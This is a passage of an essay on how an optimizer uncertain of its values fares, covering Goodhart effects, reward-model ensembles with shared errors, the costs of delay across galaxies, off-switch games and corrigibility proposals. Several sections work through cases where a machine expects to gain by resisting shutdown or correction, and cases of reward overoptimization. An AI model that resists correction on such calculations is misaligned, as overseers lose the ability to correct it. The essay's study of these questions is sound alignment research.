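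How much this helps depends on what people agree to fund. The essay's examples of poor choices include punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing, and turning large parts of space into nature preserves, which its authors would consider worthless. Coordination could then replace personal projects of small value with shared projects of no value.

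## When the true values are not among the candidates

An optimizer can pursue only the candidate values on its list, whether it maximizes a blend of them, splits its resources among them or simulates a bargain between them. Estimates of the loss so far have mostly been based on the assumption that the true values are on that list, with roughly the credence they deserve. If the true values are missing, the loss can be far larger than the optimizer's own estimate.

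In the running example, an optimizer that fills the universe with the hybrid good expects to lose 0.41. Suppose there is really a 20% chance that the true values are a fourth set, D, which the optimizer has never considered, and that the hybrid good is worthless according to D. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47, and the expected loss is 0.53. The optimizer still calculates a loss of 0.41 because its formula leaves out D. The earlier limit on the loss, 1 minus the highest credence, also fails because it leaves out D.

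The result is better if D has something in common with the listed values. In the model that treats values as arrows, suppose D has a cosine of 0.5 with every listed candidate, the listed candidates have the same cosine with one another, and they are equally likely. The optimizer picks the outcome in the direction of their average. That outcome's score on D is 0.5 divided by the length of the average arrow. The average arrow gets shorter as the list grows, so the score rises.

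| Candidates on the list | Score on each of them | Score on the omitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With a hundred candidates, being left off the list barely lowers D's score. But a long list helps only to the extent that D has something in common with the candidates. If D's cosine with each of them were 0.1, its score with a hundred candidates would be just 0.14, and if the cosine were zero, no list would help, however long.

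### How the true values go missing

Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* describes two ways this can happen. One is the bias against complicated values mentioned earlier. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra binary digit it takes to describe. Values that need ten more digits than a simple proxy then start with about a thousandth of the proxy's weight. Only evidence about cases where the two differ can make up for this. If both lead to the same choices in almost every situation people have ever faced, the penalty can remain even after a great deal of data.

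Even a small penalty can be expensive. Suppose the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already include one, because C takes two more digits to describe than A or B. Without it, C would have four times as much weight, and the credences would be about 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. By these corrected credences, the hybrid good is worth only 0.37, while devoting the universe to C would be worth 0.50. The optimizer chooses the hybrid good and expects to lose 0.41, but its expected loss is really 0.63. (This assumes that the penalty is a mistake. Simpler moral theories may deserve some extra credence.)

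The true values can also be absent from the mixture altogether. Armstrong writes that this is typical when designers rely on a few simple proxies that match what they want under familiar conditions. He thinks solving this problem is probably the most important task in the area.

If the true values are among the candidates but have too little credence, Armstrong suggests finding a way to raise it or, failing that, making the optimizer treat the candidates more evenly. For example, equal shares would guarantee C a third of the galaxies however low its credence fell. But no division of the galaxies sets any aside for values that nobody has listed.

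### What an optimizer must know before a proxy looks bad

A cautious optimizer could assign some credence to the possibility that the true values are not among its candidates. This would improve its estimate of the loss but might not change its actions.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* writes the true value function as *U* = *V* + *W*, where *V* is a proxy and *W* is its unknown error. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out in expectation. The policy that maximizes *V* then has the highest expected true value, even if the optimizer is certain that *V* is wrong.

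People who cite Goodhart's law usually mean the stronger claim that maximizing the proxy turns out worse than some default policy. In Armstrong's example, a nail factory uses the number of straight pieces of metal as its proxy for the number of nails. A powerful optimizer would turn the world's metal into rods and make hardly any nails. With the opposite error, the true goal would be twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. The two errors are therefore not equally likely, so they no longer cancel.

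To say that maximizing the proxy is worse than the default is to say that

*W*(default) − *W*(proxy's favourite) > *V*(proxy's favourite) − *V*(default).

The right-hand side is what the optimizer seems to gain by leaving the default. An optimizer that accepts this inequality should average only over the errors that satisfy it, and will then maximize something other than *V*. Armstrong adds that a more powerful optimizer seems to gain more, so the inequality rules out more errors.

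A reader of the post objects that this knowledge counts against only one policy. Suppose, for example, that the default scores 0 on the proxy, with no error, and the top-scoring plan scores 1, with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the optimizer learns that this plan is worse than the default, the error must be below −1. The average error is then about −1.53, so the plan's expected true value is about −0.53. But a slightly different plan might score 0.99 and have an unrelated error. Its expected true value is still 0.99, so the optimizer switches to that plan and is hardly any safer. It would return to the default only if it thought the two plans' errors had a correlation above about 0.65.

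The optimizer therefore needs to know how the proxy goes wrong across a range of plans. Another commenter asks where an AI that has only the proxy could learn this.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth offers a condition that covers many plans at once. He starts from the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, in which maximizing a proxy pushes every feature it ignores to its minimum, and points out that this is not always bad. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and a world is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which loses 36% of the attainable value. That world is worse than a starting point with 3 of each, but slightly better than one with 2 of each.

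Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy will eventually leave us worse off than we are now if the proxy ignores some feature that is above its minimum today, and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This rules out both the favourite and near-favourite plans in the example above, provided that both sacrifice the feature. But the optimizer can use this condition only if it knows which feature is being ignored. If it knows only that there is one, its safest course is to change very little.

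Comparing a plan with the present is also less useful at cosmic scale. Nearly all reachable galaxies are probably empty now, so a plan could greatly improve on the present and still lose almost all the attainable value.

### Independent errors and shared omissions

Having several candidates helps if they are wrong in different ways, as in the example where ten candidates each left out a different factor, but not if they all leave out the same factor.

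Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same contrast for AI "judges", which are models that score the answers of other models. Suppose there are *J* judges whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² [1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*].

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second term approaches ρσ². The panel is as good as *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) judges with independent errors.

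| Correlation between errors | 4 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, because disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose each answer is worse than it looks by an amount that varies from answer to answer, and every judge overrates it by exactly that amount. The scores are then the same as if the answers were as good as they look and the judges did not make this error.

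The same applies to an optimizer's candidate values. If A, B and C all leave out variety, a future without it loses no value under any of them. This agreement is no evidence that the list is complete.

A theorem about training language models supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that learns to maximize the average of several faulty reward functions, which score its answers numerically. If the errors are unbiased, then as the number of functions grows, the model's performance approaches what it would achieve with the true reward. Averaging does not remove errors that the functions share.

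Maximizing the lowest of the candidates' scores instead of their average would not solve the problem either. This protects against a bad plan when at least one candidate gives the plan a low score, but if every candidate scores the plan too high, the lowest score is too high as well.

### What training experiments have found

Researchers can test these ideas by choosing a true reward, training a system on a faulty one, and measuring how well the system does on the true one.

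#### Moving the proxy away from the true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. They generated two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They then optimized each proxy with increasing force. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. A fall was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

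Their explanation fits the earlier discussion of frontiers. They measure the distance between two reward functions by an angle, as in the arrow model, but the set of possible behaviours has flat faces and sharp corners, unlike a ball. Optimization first moves straight towards higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which can lead to a corner where the true reward is low.

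The 19.3% includes every case where the true reward falls, however slightly, and leaves out cases where it levels off far below its best without ever falling. It therefore doesn't estimate how much is lost by not knowing the true values.

Karwowski and colleagues also tested a rule for stopping early. The system stops once further changes in its behaviour gain so little proxy reward that they might lower the true reward. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. With a correct limit, it prevented the fall in true reward in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. An optimizer that has overlooked something important is likely to set the limit too low, and may then do as badly as one that never stops.

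#### The average against the worst case

Several groups have studied ensembles of reward models, which score text. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth. They trained five smaller models on its preferences, varying only the random seed. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the researchers chose the answer with the highest average score, the highest minimum score, or the highest average after subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the five models.

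With accurate training data, all three methods improved the final result by up to about 30% over a typical single model. The researchers then reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. The gains rose to as much as 75%, but with selection by the average, considering more answers eventually made the chosen one worse. The two cautious methods avoided this. When the researchers trained the language model on the scores instead of just selecting among its answers, the cautious methods reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

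Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less reason for optimism. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, for 25 per task and model size. They then compared ensembles whose members came from different language models with ensembles whose members came from the same one. On a summarization task, they used the reward scores to select summaries and counted how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than output produced without selection.

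| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A typical single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same original model | 87.3% |
| Average of five from different original models | 90% |

More diverse ensembles therefore did better. Taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other methods, and taking the average was usually best or close to it.

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five errors that every member shared. After training to be helpful, the assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be false. The ensemble rewarded these habits too. The researchers suggest that the members disagree about borderline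 cases but make the same mistakes about text very unlike their training data.

#### Results from 2026

Newer results support the more cautious conclusion. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli in which nine judges had about two effective votes.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring a loss. Five judges scored 32 answers from a small language model for each of 120 mathematics problems. A perfect judge could have picked a correct answer for about 37% of the problems. Selecting answers using the judge that had done best on earlier problems gave a correct answer for 7.5%, compared with 10.0% using the average of all five scores and 10.8% using the lowest of the five. The differences between the average and the other methods were too small to be reliable.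 Even the best method lost about 70% of the attainable value, though this was a single task and a weak model wrote the answers.

It is unclear whether an optimizer should prefer the average or the worst case. Optimizing for the worst case clearly helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy data, but it helped little elsewhere. There is more consistent evidence that neither method removes shared errors.

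#### Agents with two moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave agents actual moral theories to combine. The agents act in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. In these worlds, every harm counts under utilitarianism, but only harms the agent causes count under deontology.

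The researchers compared two ways of combining the theories, variance voting and Nash voting. Variance voting normalizes each theory's scores for the available actions by their variance, then weights them by the theory's credence. In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes and learns to use it to its own advantage. With only one decision to make, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, even if the other had far more at stake. It also ignored compromises, such as diverting the trolley towards two people when utilitarianism favoured pushing one man in front of it and deontology favoured doing nothing. Variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

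Variance voting had a different fault. When the researchers added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, agents became less willing to divert the trolley, even though none of them ever chose the new action. In a single decision with ten people on the track and no doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the action raises that threshold to about 77%, because it makes the range of utilitarian scores so wide that the difference between one death and ten is small by comparison.

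These experiments show how a blend behaves but do not measure how much it loses, because neither theory counts as the true one. They also do not test what happens when values are missing from the candidates, since Ecoffet and Lehman fixed the theories and their credences in advance.

### From training runs to galaxies

The algebra of shared errors applies to any number of options, but the measured effects may not hold for larger numbers. Coste and colleagues selected the best of at most 12,500 answers, whereas an optimizer arranging matter across galaxies might in effect choose among 10¹⁰⁰ designs or more. If errors are normally distributed, the largest one among *K* options is roughly √(2 log *K*) standard deviations. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, the largest error would be about 0.43 among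 12,500 options and about 2.1 among 10¹⁰⁰. The largest error would grow much faster with *K* if the errors had heavier tails, a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang study.

Most of the experimental results are also on the wrong scale for estimating a cosmic loss. We can't work out from a 30% improvement in a reward model's score what fraction of the best attainable score the system reached. The mathematics test does give this fraction, but only for choosing among 32 answers.

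Reward models make mistakes because they learn from limited and noisy data, so more data or more varied models can help. But an optimizer may also lack a value because nobody has thought of it, and then more examples of people's present judgements might leave it out too.

Finally, these researchers could recognize a shared error because they had something outside the ensemble to compare it with, such as a larger model or the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Such checks are less dependable when there is no agreed answer. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the choice of judge could reverse the verdict. Moral questions have no set of correct answers to check against. The obvious outside check on an optimizer's values is human judgement,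 which may well have supplied its list of candidates.

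## Waiting and learning before committing

An optimizer that is unsure of its values, or suspects that its list of candidate values is incomplete, could wait and learn more before committing its galaxies. Whether it should wait depends on how much it could gain from learning and how much it would lose in the meantime.

### What learning could be worth

Learning the true values before acting would recover exactly what the optimizer loses by not knowing them, so learning can never gain more than that loss. In the running example, the hybrid good scores 0.59 on the blend, so learning about A, B and C could add at most 0.41.

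Most learning is imperfect. Suppose an adviser names the true candidate with a fixed probability and otherwise names one of the other two at random.

| How often the adviser is right | Expected value | Remaining cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The 60% adviser adds little, partly because information has value only if it might change the choice, and the optimizer would still choose the hybrid good whenever this adviser named B. The optimizer would always follow the 80% adviser, whose advice removes about half of the loss. Learning only whether C was true could help nearly as much. The optimizer would devote everything to C if it was true and produce the hybrid good if not, for an expected value of 0.79.

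### What a delay costs

While an optimizer waits, stars burn their fuel and galaxies move out of reach. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost as a result. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars, and that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

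Each year of delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is available. Ord calculates that about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable, which reduces the affectable universe by one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of it, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%.

For linear values, waiting is worthwhile if better use of the remaining galaxies makes up for having fewer of them. In the running example, halving the loss from ignorance would raise the expected value from 0.59 to 0.795. The optimizer would then break even with 0.59/0.795, or 74%, of the galaxies. Losing the other 26% would take about 1.5 billion years at Ord's rate.

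In general, if the loss from ignorance starts at *L* and learning halves it, the optimizer can lose up to a fraction (*L*/2)/(1 − *L*/2) of the galaxies before waiting becomes worse than acting immediately.

| Cost of ignorance before learning | Galaxies it can afford to lose | Longest wait that halving the cost would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 25 million years |
| 0.10 | 5.3% | 270 million years |
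| 0.41 | 26% | 1.5 billion years |
| 0.90 | 82% | 10 billion years |

Bostrom similarly argues that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An existential risk is one that threatens extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.) This figure allows for an annual loss of up to one part in a billion, five times Ord's rate. Even at that rate, the optimizer in the running example could wait 300 million years.

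Delay affects other kinds of value differently. If one galaxy is enough to satisfy a saturating value, waiting sacrifices almost none of it, because the Milky Way and its neighbours will stay within reach. If only people alive today count, a century's delay could sacrifice nearly everything. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view has to balance safety against the speed of progress, since people now alive will benefit only if new technology arrives before they die. An optimizer could avoid much of this conflict by developing medicine at once and postponing only its decision about distant galaxies.

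The optimizer could also send out ships before deciding what they should build. By Ord's figures, a radio message sent a billion years from now could still reach about 80% of the galaxies reachable today. But the settlers would have to leave most of their resources unused until the message came, and then obey it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 1.5 billion years holds only if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. A catastrophe that destroyed the civilisation would lose every galaxy at once, so waiting is no longer worthwhile once the total chance of one exceeds 26%. At an annual risk of one in a million, the chance reaches 26% in about 300,000 years. At one in 10,000, it does so in about 3,000 years, and the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion hardly matter.

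A risk counts against waiting only if the optimizer could avoid it by committing sooner. A civilisation with settlements in many galaxies might be equally safe whether or not it had decided what to do with those galaxies. Haste can also be dangerous. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy, by just one part in 5 billion.

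Rivals who do not wait are a more serious problem. If a rival would take everything and produce nothing of value, the optimizer can again accept at most a 26% chance of losing to it. If the rival's universe would be worth 0.3, the limit rises to about 41%. Several groups might all rush because none trusts the others to wait, even if each would prefer that everyone waited. Bostrom adds that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be of reaching it before aliens settle part of it.

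A civilisation's values might also change for reasons unrelated to learning. Ord warns that over billions of years they could drift so far that the civilisation no longer pursued its original aims, though he thinks it unclear whether this would usually be for better or worse. An optimizer can separate drift from learning by checking whether it could predict the change. If it reasons well, it cannot predict which way new evidence will move its credences, because it would already have adjusted them. So if it can predict that its credence in A will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever the arguments turn out to be, it should not treat the rise as learning.

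Finally, more thought might not settle the question. Philosophers who write about the long-term future use the term "long reflection" for a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same view. People may agree today partly because they have done so little moral reflection, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same place are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

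Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreement is especially unlikely if there are no objective moral facts. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, as in Carlsmith's example. When reflecting, some people might also trust their initial intuitions while others prefer simple theories. Agreement is more likely if there are objective moral facts, but the truth might seem so alien that people would not want to act on it.

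Advanced AI could make reflection much faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. Reflection might then quickly settle most of what it ever could, and there would be no reason to wait for the rest. An optimizer should keep waiting only while another year of thought adds more expected value than the delay loses. If the expected value is 0.8 and the annual risk of losing all of it is one in 10,000, a year's thought would have to add more than 0.00008.

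### Spread and the rule against guessing

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes waiting part of his plan for an AI that follows people's better-informed wishes. He calls it "spread" when the AI cannot predict what someone would want. For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on random events, unknown facts or calculations too hard to carry out.

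Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from two other problems. "Muddle" means that a person's wishes contradict one another. For example, someone might refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. He describes all three measures as provisional.

An optimizer that maximizes the blend would treat a 30% chance as a weight of 0.3 and act. When humanity's future choices are hard to predict, Yudkowsky's AI would instead keep options open and wait for people to decide. If spread (unpredictability) and muddle (inconsistency) became too great, a young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

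The AI would also need much stronger evidence to promote something than to prevent its loss. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the existing cheesecakes.

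One reason for this asymmetry is that delay does little harm. People can make more cheesecake later if it turns out to matter, but they may not be able to replace something unique. Another reason applies when the spread comes from choices that people have not yet made. There may then be no fact for the AI to discover, so if it guessed, it would be making the decision for them.

The rule is harder to justify if the spread will never shrink, because keeping options open makes sense only if someone will eventually use them. According to Arbital's later account of the proposal, the AI should leave alone matters on which people's extrapolated wishes still conflict. For example, it would protect people from an AI that wanted to turn them into paperclips, but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. That works for pizza because people can choose for themselves. But if nobody ever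 decided how to use the galaxies, they would stay empty, which would be a total loss under a linear value.

### Machines that learn from people

Assistance games formalize this idea for AI systems that learn from people. In an assistance game, a human knows what they want and a machine does not. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list three principles for these games: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

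Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell use a game of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. The machine can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −1. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the human decide, a rational human will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7. The extra 0.3 is the value of the information in the human's decision. With a rational human, this value is never negative, so the machine never has a reason to disable its off switch.

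The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it assigned the plan a 95% chance of being good, deferring would be worth 0.95 and acting 0.90, a difference of only 0.05.

Human mistakes further reduce the incentive to defer. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.7 − *e* in the original example, so the machine defers only if *e* is below 0.3. More generally, when a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the machine defers if the human is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also finds a linear relationship between how uncertain an agent is and how rational the human must be, though not in all of its models.

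Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a human makes mistakes, the machine will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's preferences, rather than relying on a single best guess. They also point out that people can seem irrational when choosing between options they cannot compare. Someone might choose one option today and the other tomorrow, and the machine could take this as a reason to trust them less.

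Even perfectly rational people may know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine with private information will sometimes avoid shutdown because this serves the human's interests. For example, the machine might know that a plan is safe but have no way to tell a human who is about to shut it down. More communication never lowers their shared expected payoff. But when they can exchange only limited information, communication sometimes makes the machine defer less.

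### The problem of fully updated deference

In all these results, the machine defers because people know something that it does not. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, argue that the machine has no such reason to defer if it can learn what people know while keeping control. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose a machine has the three candidates from the running example and expects people to achieve 0.8 of the attainable value if they shut it down, whichever candidate is true. It prefers being shut down to producing the hybrid good at once, which would achieve only 0.59. But it could also resist shutdown, study people until it knew which candidate was true, and then achieve nearly 1. A machine that foresees this option has a reason to resist from the beginning.

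Designers cannot easily avoid the problem by making the uncertainty permanent. If the machine believes that people act on the true values, it can learn about those values by watching them. If it believes that their behaviour provides no evidence about those values, it has no reason to expect them to do better after shutting it down.

The machine can stop deferring before it becomes certain. It stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to learn enough to make the search worthwhile. It then maximizes the blend of the remaining candidates and behaves from then on like an agent with a single fixed goal.

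This would do little harm if the true values were among the candidates and the machine could identify them, but it could be disastrous if they were missing. Suppose the true values are D, the omitted set from the earlier example, and people would devote the universe to D if they regained control. If a universe devoted to D would score 0.3 on each of A, B and C, the machine would expect to lose 0.7 by accepting correction and only 0.41 by producing the hybrid good. The hybrid good is worthless on D, so people would regard that choice as a total loss. Telling the machine this would not change its decision unless it could come to give D some credence.

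*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, gives a cruder example. An AI believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but does not know which colour. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips, even though people might have hoped that its uncertainty would make it accept shutdown.

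### Can the machine end up permanently wrong?

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, replied in the same post that the paperclip example works only because the machine starts by giving zero probability to everything people might actually want. He argued that a well-designed machine would begin with a broad range of possibilities, narrow them gradually, and act cautiously or ask permission in the meantime. It would also let people stop it even from observing them, unless it was certain that observing was harmless.

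Russell added that a small error might not matter. If the machine's final values were close enough to give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the machine. This is true, but it assumes that the error has little effect on the outcome. The earlier examples of near misses showed that a value function can be almost right about ordinary situations and still rank a worthless future highest.

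Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle on an average far from real human values. He agreed that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than a full description of them, so looking for one was progress. But he argued that a machine would not let people repair a faulty rule, and only a perfect rule would need no correction. The blog post concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether a machine could acquire a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

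Yudkowsky's concern has some support. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result that a machine with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues more optimistically that an agent may want to keep running in general but still prefer to stop when asked. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could have terrible results, especially if people can say how worried they are. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects an AI to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe needs to explain why it would be so confused about human preferences or care so little about them.

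This is a strong reply if the machine recognizes the catastrophe as bad. But the warning has little effect if the future would be bad only according to D and the machine gives D no credence. The machine could reserve some credence for values it has not thought of. Suppose it starts with 10% credence that its list is incomplete, and expects people to try to shut it down 90% of the time if the list is incomplete and 5% if it is complete. If they try, its credence that something is missing rises to two thirds. If the hybrid good is worthless on the missing values, its expected value falls from 0.53 to about 0.20, so shutdown has a much higher expected value than going ahead.

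The machine might still prefer to keep control and find out what was missing. But avoiding delay gives it little reason to resist being replaced. If people took a century to build a better machine, the delay would lose only one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies, so even a tiny risk of harm from resisting would outweigh the time saved. To accept replacement, the machine would also have to believe that its replacement would learn at least as well as it could. A machine with a faulty learning rule might expect a repaired one to reach the wrong conclusions.

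### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Several recent proposals try to make machines accept correction even when they have nothing left to learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to satisfy human preferences, and nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. It presents a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept changes to that goal.

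Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can guarantee all the standard requirements of corrigibility, or openness to correction, across a class of situations where the agent can tamper with its own reward and some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still earn it some reward. He proposes giving the agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. No gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over everything else.

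A machine like this would accept correction even after it had learned all it could, and even if it calculated that correction would lose most of the attainable value, as the argument about fully updated deference requires. The difficulty is giving the machine these priorities accurately. Nayebi shows that if it learns them with small errors, the probability of a safety failure in a single decision is at most proportional to their size.

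*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time, so it has no reason to give anything up to run longer.

Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins on a grid and can extend the game from two moves to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about the game's length chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. An optimizer built this way would also have no reason to make sure it ran long enough to finish learning.

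An agent's deference to people protects them only if they use their control over it well. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and that an agent can do good without being corrigible. His agent is beneficial on average if shutting it down is not itself harmful and people always stop it when they expect its plan to be worse than shutdown. People may fail to stop it if its values leave out something that they have also overlooked.
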